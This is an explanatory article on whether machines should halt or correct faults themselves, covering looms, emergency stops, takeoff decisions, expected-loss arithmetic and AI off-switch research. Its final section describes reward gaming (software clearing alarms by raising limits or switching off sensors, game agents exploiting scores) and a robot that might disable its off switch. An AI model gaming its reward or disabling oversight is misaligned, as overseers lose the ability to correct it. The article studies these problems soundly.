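# Automatic correction versus halting: human oversight of fast machine responses

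## How halting differs from correcting

Many machines run without a person at the controls, so their designers must decide in advance how they respond to faults. Some machines stop and leave the next step to a person. Others choose and apply a remedy themselves, and people learn of the fault afterwards or not at all. Engineers have used both designs for about a century, sometimes in the same machine. The choice has become a question of human oversight because software can now respond to a fault before anyone has read the alert, and some software devises its own remedies.

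A power loom is a simple example of the halting design. Cloth is woven from lengthwise threads, the warp, and a crosswise thread, the weft. Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, completed his power loom in 1897 with a device that stopped the machine when the weft broke or ran out. Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* explains that a loom that keeps running after a break produces cloth with a missing thread. The device stopped the loom but left an operator to fix the thread. By 1905 Toyoda's looms also stopped when a warp thread broke, and because nobody had to watch for breaks any longer, one operator could run several looms.

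For example, a program might manage the servers behind an online shop. When one server stops answering requests, the program restarts it, reroutes its traffic to other machines, or deletes files to free a full disk, without asking a person first. Any of these might fix the fault, but a restart discards whatever the server held in memory, rerouted traffic may overload the next machine, and the deleted files may include the only copy of an order.

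The loom's response is a *halt*, which ends or suspends operation after a fault and leaves the next decision to a person. It works because a stationary loom is in a *safe state*, a condition in which a system can remain without causing further harm. The server program makes a *machine-chosen correction*, an action intended to remove or limit a fault that the system selects and executes itself. A *false correction* is one that fails, makes the fault worse, or responds to a fault that did not exist.

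### The control loop

Any response to a fault follows some version of the same loop: detect the fault, diagnose it, choose an action, carry it out, and check the result. Automatic correction and halting differ in how much of this loop the machine performs.

Automatic correction and halting both depend on detecting a fault, so detection errors affect both. Detection usually means comparing a measurement with a limit. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* describes the practice at NASA, where engineers choose which variables to monitor, such as tank pressure or voltage, and set yellow and red limits for each. They also set a "persistence", the time a reading must stay beyond its limit before it counts as a fault. A longer persistence reduces false alarms from noise but delays the detection of real faults. Sensor noise sent NASA's Kepler mission into its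 protective mode several times.

When the loom detects a fault, it goes straight to stopping, the only action available to it. The operator then diagnoses the fault, chooses a repair and checks that it has worked. Toyota later built its manufacturing method around this handover from machine to person and called it *jidoka*, loosely "automation with a human touch". As Toyota's *production system* sets out, a machine that detects an abnormality stops, a problem board called an *andon* lights up, and a person responds. Workers can also start this sequence by pulling a cord.

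Stopping the machine also helps with diagnosis. Ehrenfeld (2016), in *Lean Roundup*, cites Toyota's explanation that the equipment stays exactly as it was when the problem first occurred, which makes the cause easier to find. He also quotes Taiichi Ohno, one of the method's architects, as saying that stopping the machine "forces awareness on everyone". A server program that restarts a failed machine may fix the symptom but erase the evidence of what caused it.

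A correcting system detects a fault, diagnoses it and applies a remedy itself. *Automatic Recovery from Software Failure*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes an example in which two robot rovers searched a simulated Martian landscape for scientific targets. The experimenters placed a large rock in front of one rover, and its cameras detected the obstruction. The software traced the failure to the terrain rather than its own code, so it made a new plan that sent the second rover to view the site from another angle. There, the second rover's vision program failed because of the rock's deep shadow. The software traced this failure to the vision program rather than the plan, so it switched to a program that works in low light. The rovers finished the search without a person choosing either remedy. A halting design would have stopped the first rover at the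 rock and waited for instructions.

The last step, checking, is easy to overlook. After an emergency stop on a factory machine, somebody has to reset the machine by hand before it can run again, which is a natural time to check whether the repair has worked. A correcting system does not pause for this check unless its designers build in a pause. It has to measure for itself whether the fault has gone and whether the remedy has caused other problems, often with the same sensors and model that led to the remedy.

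### What each design has to know

In the simplest case, a halt needs a fault detector and a safe state. The loom's mechanism halts without any information about why threads break. A correction also needs a diagnosis, a prediction of what each available action would do, and a ranking of the predicted outcomes.

For the rover software to correct faults, its programmers had to write out how the components affect one another, what the system should achieve and what normal execution looks like. They had to supply more than one way of doing each task so that the software could switch between them. They also attached rewards to the states a component could be in, so that the software could weigh benefits against drawbacks. *Automatic Recovery from Software Failure* lists the consequences of errors in these models: missed faults, incorrect diagnoses, and blame for components that work properly. A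 loom with a bad detector stops for no reason and loses some production, whereas software with a bad diagnosis may "repair" a healthy component and break it.

Better engineering can improve diagnosis and prediction. The ranking is another matter. Suppose the disk fills up on a clinic's booking server. Deleting old logs keeps the booking page open but destroys the record of who looked at which patient's file. Closing the page preserves the record and turns patients away. Moving the logs elsewhere saves both, at the price of an hour's slow service. An engineer could predict all three outcomes perfectly and still not know which to pick, because the answer depends on what the clinic and its patients care about. This is where human preferences enter a correction. A system that acts alone has to carry some stand-in for them, perhaps a priority list or a table of costs. (Decision theorists combine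 such costs with probabilities into an expected loss for each option.)

Halting also relies on a preference. A loom that stops itself when something goes wrong does so because someone judged an idle loom better than spoiled cloth. But a person made that single comparison once, in advance, with time to think. Software that corrects a fault has to apply its ranking of outcomes while the fault is happening, possibly to outcomes nobody considered when writing the ranking.

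In Toyoda's later work, the response to an exhausted weft changed from halting to correction. His early looms stopped when the weft ran out. His Type G loom of 1924 replaced the empty shuttle with a full one without slowing down, but still stopped when a thread broke, according to the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Mechanical Engineering Heritage No. 16*. Baudin (2015), in *Jidoka isn't just about "stop and fix"*, explains that nobody had managed to automate replacing the bobbin inside the shuttle. Toyoda saw that workers could load spare shuttles beforehand and the machine could swap the whole shuttle. Baudin objects that people who equate jidoka with stopping forget this half of it. The division of labour makes sense because an empty shuttle has one cause and one remedy, which leaves nothing to diagnose or rank, whereas a broken thread may have any of several causes. According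 to the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology, a single worker could run 30 to 50 Type G looms.

### A halt is also an action

It is tempting to treat stopping as the absence of action. Machine builders know better, and their standard for electrical equipment, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), known to engineers as IEC 60204-1, has a clause on how a machine may stop. (The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission.) Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a trade-press guide in which equipment makers answer a reader's question, explains the three categories:

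- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once and lets them run down, as if someone had pulled the plug.
- Category 1 keeps the power on long enough to brake the machine to a standstill and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on, as in an ordinary pause in production.

Cutting the power at once is not always the safest way to stop a machine. One of the engineers in the guide gives the example of a heavy flywheel, which may keep spinning dangerously for a long time without power, so it is better to brake it first. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a category 2 machine can start again with no further precaution. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the separate standard on emergency stops, notes that the stop overrides all other functions but must not disable devices for releasing trapped people.

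What a safe halt requires depends on the system being stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems regulate stopping, begins with the escalator, where anyone can see the hazard and press the button. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, though an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. For non-emergency stops, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop", which slowed the steps to rest within 60 inches.

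A chemical plant is harder to stop safely. It holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can cause the release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. An automatic layer of sensors, logic and shutdown valves backs them up, driving the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common arrangement that Perez describes, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant to that state. Engineers call such a design *fail-safe* because a failure, including one in the control system itself, leads to the safe state.

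An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by halting. If its engines and controls stopped, the danger would grow by the second. The nearest safe state is on the ground, and something has to fly the aircraft there. The alternative is *fail-operational* design, in which the system keeps working after a fault. Bajwa uses the term for spacecraft that must keep operating through critical events. This usually relies on spare equipment. The Saturn probe Cassini, for example, had four reaction wheels to control three axes, and two main engines. Something has to work out which part has failed and switch to the spare, so a system that cannot safely halt needs at least a limited ability to correct faults. Perez points out that some certified flight-control systems even override the pilot.

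A halt differs from a correction in who decides what happens next, not in how much the machine does. A spacecraft's "safe mode" switches components on and off in a preset pattern, but it still counts as a halt because normal operation is suspended and controllers on the ground decide what to do next.

Corrections and halts can both be compared by their reversibility and reach. *Reversibility* is how likely it is that people or software can undo an action's effects, and how quickly they can do so. *Reach*, which engineers call "blast radius", is how much of a system an action affects. Restarting one server usually has a small reach, while deleting a shared database has a large one and can't be undone without a backup. Halts have reach too, since stopping one train on a railway affects those behind it. A halt also doesn't undo what has already happened. If a software agent stops halfway, somebody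 still has to deal with the messages it has sent and the tasks it has scheduled.

### From fixed rule to open-ended choice

Correcting systems differ greatly in how much they choose. Those that choose least follow fixed rules, which pair each foreseen fault with a single response, as the shuttle change did. Halting devices also follow fixed rules, so how much a system chooses does not by itself determine whether it halts or corrects. Bajwa describes preset spacecraft responses that range from doing nothing, which is sometimes right for a very unlikely or very mild fault, to sending the operators a message, to entering safe mode. People can read and test every such rule before launch, but fixed rules handle unforeseen faults poorly.

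Further along, designers write a menu of actions and the software selects from it, as with the rover's two vision programs. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) covers online services built from many small cooperating programs. It treats repair as a decision about whether to intervene, and sets a budget for false remediation, which limits how readily the controller may risk a false correction. A gate in front of the controller passes some decisions to a person before the software acts, which is called *escalation*. The gate takes account of how much human attention is available.

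At the far end, the system composes the action itself. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model with direct access to tools such as command lines and file systems. When asked to fix a failing service, it can write a repair that isn't on any list and that nobody has tested. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) treats producing a plausible repair and establishing that it is safe as separate problems. It proposes a system called GuardedAct, which simulates the repair's effects on dependent services in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and requires a minimum level of confidence that the change can be rolled back. The design also includes escalation to human review. This arrangement is sensible, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to the simulation, because the system can predict a repair's effects only as well as it can simulate them.

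The more freedom a machine has to choose its response, the less people decide in advance. With a fixed rule, people do the diagnosing and ranking months before the fault. With a menu, they still decide beforehand which actions are permissible. With open-ended choice, much of the diagnosing and ranking happens during the fault, and the machine does it unless somebody steps in.

### Approval, supervision and the decision window

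Under *approval*, a person must agree before the machine takes each action. Under *supervision*, the machine acts unless a person intervenes. The difference matters in practice when the person is asleep, busy or confused, because the machine then does nothing under approval, and the fault may continue, whereas under supervision it goes ahead even if the action is wrong.

Whether either arrangement can work depends on the *decision window*, which is the time between the detection of a fault and the point after which intervention no longer prevents the harm. For approval, the alert, the person's reading and judgment, and the action itself must all fit inside the window. A supervisor must notice what the machine is doing, recognise it as a mistake and stop it before the damage is done. Perez sketches a scenario in which an AI agent sells off an investor's holdings faster than the investor can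 read the confirmations, so the investor is formally a supervisor but has no chance to supervise. A quick way to undo the sales would leave time to object afterwards, but unwinding completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

A good halt gives a person more time to respond. When a thread breaks on a running loom, the cloth is spoiled within moments, too soon for a worker minding thirty looms to prevent it. Once the loom has stopped, the cloth gets no worse, and the worker can arrive ten minutes later and lose only production. The time gained depends on how long the system can safely stay stopped. A loom can stand idle all week, but when a hospital ventilator stops and sounds an alarm, a person has a few minutes at most to decide what to do.

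## Decision theory: when to halt, correct, wait or ask

Stopping a ventilator can do far more harm than stopping a loom, so a designer needs a way to compare losses in advance. The usual rule in decision theory is to pick the response with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over many faults of the same kind. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to find the numbers and to know when an average is a poor guide.

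### Person or machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied this method to the question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion resembles signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. It depends on the prior probability of a failure (how common failures are), the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones. Of these, only the error rates differ between the person and the machine.

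In a simple version of such a calculation, where correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss for either party is

p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the probability of a failure, m is the party's miss rate, M is the loss from a miss, f is the party's false-alarm rate and F is the loss from a false alarm.

Suppose a pump is found to have failed in one of every 1,000 checks. A human operator misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks on a healthy pump. A machine misses only 1% of failures but raises a false alarm in 1% of checks on a healthy pump. A miss costs 10,000 and a false alarm costs 100. The operator's expected loss is then about 2.1 per check and the machine's about 1.1, so the machine should have the job. Now suppose the plant buys a better pump, which fails in one of every 10,000 checks. The operator's expected loss drops to about 0.3 and the machine's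 only to about 1, so the job should go back to the operator, although neither has become more or less accurate.

By the same figures, an alarm alone is weak ground for a correction. In a million checks on the original pump, the machine would catch 990 real failures and raise 9,990 false alarms. If it repaired the pump at every alarm, about ten repairs in eleven would be false corrections. That hardly matters if the repair is harmless to a healthy pump, but it matters a great deal if the repair drains the cooling system.

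### Warning or acting

A machine that detects a danger can warn a person or deal with the danger itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared these two options with a probability model of a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. The car's computer judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe and, if so, checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes on its own.

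The computer can be wrong at both steps. When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, the chances of preventing an accident are:

- with a warning: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects the inaction) × P(driver responds properly to the warning)
- with automatic braking: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects the inaction)

Automatic braking can't prevent fewer accidents than a warning, because the warning's formula has an extra factor that is never greater than one. If that factor were 70% and the two probabilities common to both formulas were 95% and 99%, a warning would prevent 66% of the accidents and automatic braking would prevent 94%.

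Inagaki and Sheridan derive this result from assumptions rather than data. They assume that the computer's two checks fail independently, and that the alarm and the brakes work whenever the computer triggers them. The independence assumption affects only the size of the percentages, but the advantage of acting over warning depends on reliable execution. That is reasonable to assume of brakes, but much less so of software repairs, which often fail.

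The model also covers false alarms. When the road is safe, a needless warning and needless braking are equally likely, since both start from the same misjudgment. But a false warning annoys the driver and may teach them to ignore the next one, while sudden braking on a clear road may cause a collision from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan point this out but don't quantify the harm from either error or say how common dangerous situations are. They therefore show that acting prevents more accidents, but not that it is better on balance.

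To fill in the missing numbers for illustration, suppose the computer sees danger in 2% of harmless encounters with a car ahead, and an accident is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking. With the percentages above, and ignoring the small harm of a false warning, automatic braking has a lower expected loss than a warning if more than about one encounter in 14,000 is dangerous, and a higher one if fewer are.

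A second version of the model concerns a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The designer can choose a warning or one of two kinds of intervention. *Soft protection* makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still push through it. *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because the driver loses a safe chance to change lanes. With soft protection, the driver only has to push harder.

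Inagaki and Sheridan also describe driving-simulator experiments in which the computer made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it block an action they want to take.

A vehicle's computer can reduce false alarms by collecting data for longer before it judges the situation, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking doesn't require time for a person to react, so a designer who wants fewer false alarms has a reason to choose it over a warning.

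### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Braking usually brings a car closer to a safe state, but as an aircraft speeds up on its take-off run, it needs more runway to stop and has less runway left. Pilots therefore calculate a decision speed, V1, for each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The standard rule is to abort if an engine fails below V1, and to continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing if it fails at V1 or above.

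The rule is simple, but the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, choose, and begin to slow the aircraft. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) summarises a probability model of this decision in which the engine alert may be false. The pilot may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure, or may hesitate, unsure whether the alert is right. Wrong and late decisions both lead to losses, which vary with the situation.

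Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert to work out who should decide at each stage of the takeoff run. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances. A second's hesitation matters little at low speed, but near V1 it uses up runway that the aircraft needs to stop. In the original 2000 paper, Inagaki presents this as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof depends on its assumptions about errors and losses.

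Another possibility is to make the pilot's decision easier with a better display. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which action it calls for under pressure. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in an experiment that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional one. But according to Inagaki, their experiments also showed that decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

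Accident records confirm that aborting a take-off after V1 is dangerous. In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, van Es (2010), of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, examined 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which crews began to abort after V1. In 90% of them the aircraft could not stop on the runway. The sample leaves out late aborts that ended without serious trouble, so 90% is not the chance of running off the runway after a late abort. Van Es judged, with hindsight, that 44% of the aborts from 1994 onwards were unwarranted. A stop from above V1 can succeed. During a take-off from Gatwick in June 2024, the first officer pulled back the thrust levers by mistake on hearing the automated "V1" call, and the aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left, according to Masson on the website of the European Union's aviation safety agency.

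The records also show a limit to Inagaki's remedy. His model deals with engine-failure alerts, but 82% of the late aborts from 1994 onwards had reasons unrelated to the engines, such as tyre trouble or wrong control settings. Van Es explains that a crew can handle an engine failure by comparing the engine's condition with the aircraft's speed and applying a fixed rule. Other problems call for more judgment, and crews have little guidance on them. A computer that took over the engine decisions would therefore handle only a minority of cases, and the easier ones.

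### One fault, four options

An invented example brings the options together. An online shop's software discovers that the shop is charging some customers twice, and each minute of this does harm worth 2. The software has four possible responses:

- *Halt.* It closes the checkout until an engineer has dealt with the problem. The lost sales cost 20.
- *Correct.* It switches at once to a backup database. This fails one time in ten, usually because the fault lies somewhere else, and a failure scrambles the order records at a cost of 300. The expected loss is 0.1 × 300 = 30.
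- *Ask.* It leaves the checkout open and calls an engineer, who takes 5 minutes to decide. The engineer gets it wrong one time in fifty, also at a cost of 300. The expected loss is 5 × 2 + 0.02 × 300 = 10 + 6 = 16.
- *Wait.* It watches for 5 minutes to see whether the fault clears by itself, which happens one time in four, and otherwise closes the checkout. The expected loss is 5 × 2 + 0.75 × 20 = 25.

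Asking is the best option. On a busy evening, though, the double charges might do harm worth 10 a minute. The loss from asking is then 50 + 6 = 56, and halting is the best option. If the busy evening also falls during the biggest sale of the year, closing the checkout might cause a loss of 60, and then correcting is the best option.

| Situation | Halt | Correct | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
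| Ordinary day | 20 | 30 | **16** | 25 |
| Busy evening | **20** | 30 | 56 | 65 |
| Busy evening during a sale | 60 | **30** | 56 | 95 |

The rows differ only in how fast the harm builds up and what a halt costs. When a halt costs 20, asking is better than halting as long as the harm stays below 2.8 a minute. Both bring in an engineer, but a halt stops the double charging while the engineer thinks. Waiting is never the best option here. On an ordinary day it would beat asking only if more than seven in ten such faults cleared up on their own, which is plausible for a brief network glitch but not for a billing error.

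Being able to undo a correction can also change which option is best. Suppose engineers can undo three out of four failed switches to the backup, with a loss of 20 each time. The expected loss of correcting falls to 0.1 × (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 300) = 9, which makes correcting the best option in every row. Spending on a good way to undo corrections may therefore reduce losses more than spending on better diagnosis.

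The ranking also depends on what the designer counts as a loss. Inagaki describes a simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) of an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. They compared software that waited for the operator's approval, software that gave the operator a limited time to veto its action, and software that acted and then informed the operator. The version with a veto had the shortest expected completion time, while the version that acted first put the least mental load on the operator.

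### Problems with the numbers

The one-in-ten failure rate in the shop example was assumed, and real designers often have little better to work with. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's remark that the data needed to compare people with machines in a particular context are "mostly unavailable". Suppose the shop had made ten such corrections before and one had failed. A standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from under 1% to about 45%, which puts the expected loss of correcting anywhere between about 1 and 134. That range is too wide to help choose between 16 and 30. To be reasonably sure that correcting beats a halt with a loss of 20, the shop would need about 45 corrections without a failure. A new kind of fault has no such history, yet open-ended correction looks most attractive for new faults.

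The calculation for asking also assumes that the engineer can judge the fault independently. Otherwise one wrong diagnosis can lead both correcting and asking to the wrong fix. If the engineer sees only the software's own diagnosis, which is wrong one time in ten, and notices half of those errors, they will be wrong one time in twenty rather than one in fifty. The expected loss of asking on an ordinary day then rises from 16 to 25, and halting becomes the better choice because closing the checkout stops the double charges whatever caused them.

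That advantage of halting disappears where the halt is dangerous. Van Es describes a Boeing 747 taking off from Frankfurt in 1993. The captain saw a pair of buzzards over the runway just before a loud bang. One bird had gone into one engine, but the captain believed that two engines were damaged, so he aborted the takeoff above V1. The aircraft could not stop on the remaining runway, and the pilot steered it onto soft ground.

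Error rates can also shift once a machine takes over part of a job. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that Japanese authorities were wary of automatic emergency braking because drivers might come to depend on it and stop watching the road. Manufacturers at the time built such systems to soften collisions rather than prevent them. If the authorities were right, a driver's miss rate measured before the system went in would be too low afterwards. Inagaki doubted that the worry applied to emergency brakes. A driver rarely sees them work, and gains nothing from a few seconds of help that would justify risking a crash. This is an argument about incentives, though, and it would take measurements of drivers to settle the matter. (How long people take to respond, which the example set at 5 minutes, is likewise a question for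 experiments.)

Finally, an average can hide a rare disaster. If a failed correction costs 300 on average, every failure might cost about 300, or 99 in 100 might cost 30 and the hundredth 27,030, which would bankrupt the shop. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the owner has good reason to care about the difference. An average for aborted take-offs can mislead in a similar way. AINonline (2015) gives figures from a training guide by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, for about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Crews aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of those aborts, about one in 1,500, ended in a fatal accident or serious damage. In a separate set of pilots' reports that van Es cites, almost 90% of aborts happened below 100 knots, so an average over all aborts mostly describes slow ones. A pilot close to V1 who relied on it would badly underestimate the danger.

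All these calculations also presuppose that the designer knows what the people affected want, since the costs are supposed to stand for that.

### Worst-case rules and halting by default

When probabilities are unreliable, the shop can use a worst-case rule that ignores them. Decision theorists call this rule *minimax*, and it picks the option whose worst outcome does the least harm. On the shop's ordinary day, the worst outcomes cost 20 for halting, 30 for waiting, 300 for correcting and 310 for asking, so under this rule the shop should halt. It should also halt in the other two situations, including the sale, when halting costs 60 and correcting costs 30 on average. Over 100 faults like the one during the sale, halting would cost 6,000 and correcting about 3,000. Whether the extra loss is worth accepting depends on whether the shop could survive the worst case. The rule protects only against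 outcomes that someone has thought of, and it is little help on a runway, where both stopping and continuing can end in a crash.

One compromise is to rule out options with too high a chance of a serious loss, then compare the average losses of the rest. If the shop accepts at most a 5% chance of scrambling its records, it can't use automatic correction, and asking narrowly beats halting during the sale, with an average loss of 56 against 60. The false-remediation budget in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* is a limit of this general kind. Applying such a limit still requires an estimate of how often corrections fail, but the estimate only has to be accurate enough to show which side of the limit an option falls on.

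Another reply is to halt by default and allow a correction only when the diagnosis is nearly certain. Minimizing expected loss supports this rule when halts cause little loss. Suppose a correction causes a loss of 300 if the diagnosis is wrong and none if it is right. If a halt causes a loss of 20, correcting has the lower expected loss only when the diagnosis is more than about 93% certain. If a halt causes a loss of 60, the threshold falls to 80%. The rule's weakness is that the software has to estimate its own certainty, and the estimate may be too high for a fault unlike any it has handled before. A cautious designer could require a halt for every unfamiliar fault, however high the estimate.

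Airlines use something close to this default during takeoff. As van Es explains, some operators and manufacturers set a speed, typically 80 or 100 knots, up to which the crew should abort for any failure or warning. Between that speed and V1, they should abort only for an engine failure or a condition that affects the safe handling of the aircraft. After V1, they should abort only if the aircraft is unsafe to fly. The default shifts from stopping to continuing as stopping gets more dangerous. Most modern aircraft also suppress system warnings during the fast part of the takeoff run, so that a minor fault doesn't prompt a needless abort.

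This arrangement spares pilots most of the weighing because others have already done it and expressed the result as two speeds. The exception after V1 is harder to settle in advance. Van Es found that crews often have no reference for what makes an aircraft unsafe to fly, so they must still make the hardest diagnosis themselves when they have the least time.

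## Formal proposals for matching corrections to human preferences

Every calculation so far has used costs that a designer wrote down before the fault. If the designer left one out, a bad correction can look like the best one.

Suppose a chemical plant gives its repair software one point for every pressure alarm it clears. The software could open a relief valve, which takes ten minutes and works nine times in ten. It could also raise the alarm limit, which takes a second and always clears the alarm. Raising the limit is the better correction by points, but it doesn't change the pressure in the tank. The designer could forbid changes to the limit, but the software could still clear the alarm by switching off the sensor.

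Researchers call it *reward misspecification* when the reward, the score a machine is designed to maximise, differs from what its designers want. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions two examples from video games. One program let its character die on purpose rather than enter a level where points were harder to score at first. Another, which had learned its reward from people's judgments, exploited a flaw in that reward by hitting a Pong ball back and forth forever.

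Designers can correct a reward once they see its effects, but Turner and colleagues point out that this is too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that limit harm even when the stated goal is wrong.

### Uncertainty about the goal

One approach is to make the machine unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it has only an estimate of how good or bad a particular action would be. It can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. Every outcome in which the robot ends up off has a value of zero.

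Suppose the action is a database repair that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot's options are worth:

- *Acting at once:* 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- *Deferring to a person who always decides correctly:* 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- *Switching itself off:* 0

Deferring is best because the person allows the good repairs and blocks the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of deferring over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

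- P(action is good) × average gain when it is good
- P(action is bad) × average loss when it is bad

If the person decides correctly, the robot can never expect to do worse by letting them choose whether to switch it off, and it expects to do better whenever it thinks its action could turn out either well or badly. This is because the person's decision carries information. If they switch the robot off, the action would have done harm, so a robot that wants what is best for them loses nothing.

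The original game doesn't include any harm from delay, but a real fault often gets worse while a person thinks. If the delay does harm c, deferring is worth 7 − c, so it is no longer the better choice once c is more than 6. If the harm grows by 2 a minute, the person has three minutes to decide. The engineer in the online shop example, who needed five, would be too slow.

When the machine is more confident in its repair, there is even less time for a human to check it. If the repair has a 95% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5, an advantage of 1 that half a minute of delay would cancel. Skipping a slower check is right if the 95% is accurate, but overconfident software will also skip checks when its repairs are more likely to be bad than it estimates.

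A harmful halt also makes deferring less valuable. Suppose that switching the robot off causes a loss of its own, as it would for a ventilator or an aircraft. The person then blocks a bad action only if the halt does less harm than the action. With the original probabilities, the values are:

| Loss from a halt | Acting at once | Deferring | Longest delay worth accepting, as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
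| 0 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a halt is as harmful as a false correction, the person's veto has no value. The person then needs a third option, such as a different correction.

People also make mistakes. If a person misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad actions, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, before subtracting any loss from delay. This beats acting at once as long as the person errs less than about 46% of the time. The limit is this high because the robot's own judgment is worth so little here. When the robot is 95% sure, the limit falls to about 9.5%, so a person who is wrong one time in ten is no longer quite worth asking, though well worth asking in the first case.

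Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which people err more often when less is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of deferring is

σ² × r − |μ| × P(overruled)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate, a measure of uncertainty. The term r is how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and P(overruled) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is better when the robot is unsure and the person is more willing to allow actions with higher true value, but not when the robot is fairly sure and the person overrules it more or less at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

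By the same reasoning, a robot that is completely certain of the action's value will defer only to a person who never makes a mistake. A designer could make the robot very unsure instead, but it would then be less useful because it couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. This is a problem for open-ended correction, where the choice of actions is widest.

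*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance in a version where chance determines whether the person is rational. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that an irrational person in that version always picks the worst option, which real people don't do. In their version, the robot learns the person's preferences from a record of their choices, and the person sometimes errs when two options are close in value. They prove that if the person can err, the robot will stay under supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty, though this doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

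They also show that a person can look irrational without being so. In the clinic whose server has a full disk, an engineer may care about both patients' access and the record of who read their files, with no fixed rule for trading one off against the other. If the software requires a choice between closing the booking page and deleting the logs, the engineer may choose one on Tuesday and the other on Friday. Software that assumes a single ranking will treat the difference as error, and if it also treats its own estimate as certain, it will bypass the engineer.

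Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't rank two options, and having the software keep several measures of value instead of one. Deferring to a rational person is then never worse than acting alone. But if neither option is better on every measure, the software has no basis for choosing, and a problem such as a disk filling up continues while it waits.

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from that person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. The game does not cover repeated interactions between the same robot and person, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also leaves these for later work. Repair software deals with the same engineers every week, so each side's behaviour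 could come to depend on what the other did last time.

### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to make the machine pay for disrupting things it has no need to touch. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of software that removes a computer virus and should not delete files unnecessarily. Designers can't list every harmful side effect in advance, so they subtract a general penalty from the reward:

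total reward = reward for the task − β × (deviation from a baseline)

The weight β sets how much disruption a task can justify. With a suitable weight, a robot would still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. It would walk around a vase rather than knock it over, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

To apply the formula, a designer has to decide how to measure deviation. A simple measure is whether the machine could still get back to the baseline, but then a single irreversible action brings the maximum penalty. After breaking one vase, a robot could break a hundred more without adding to the penalty.

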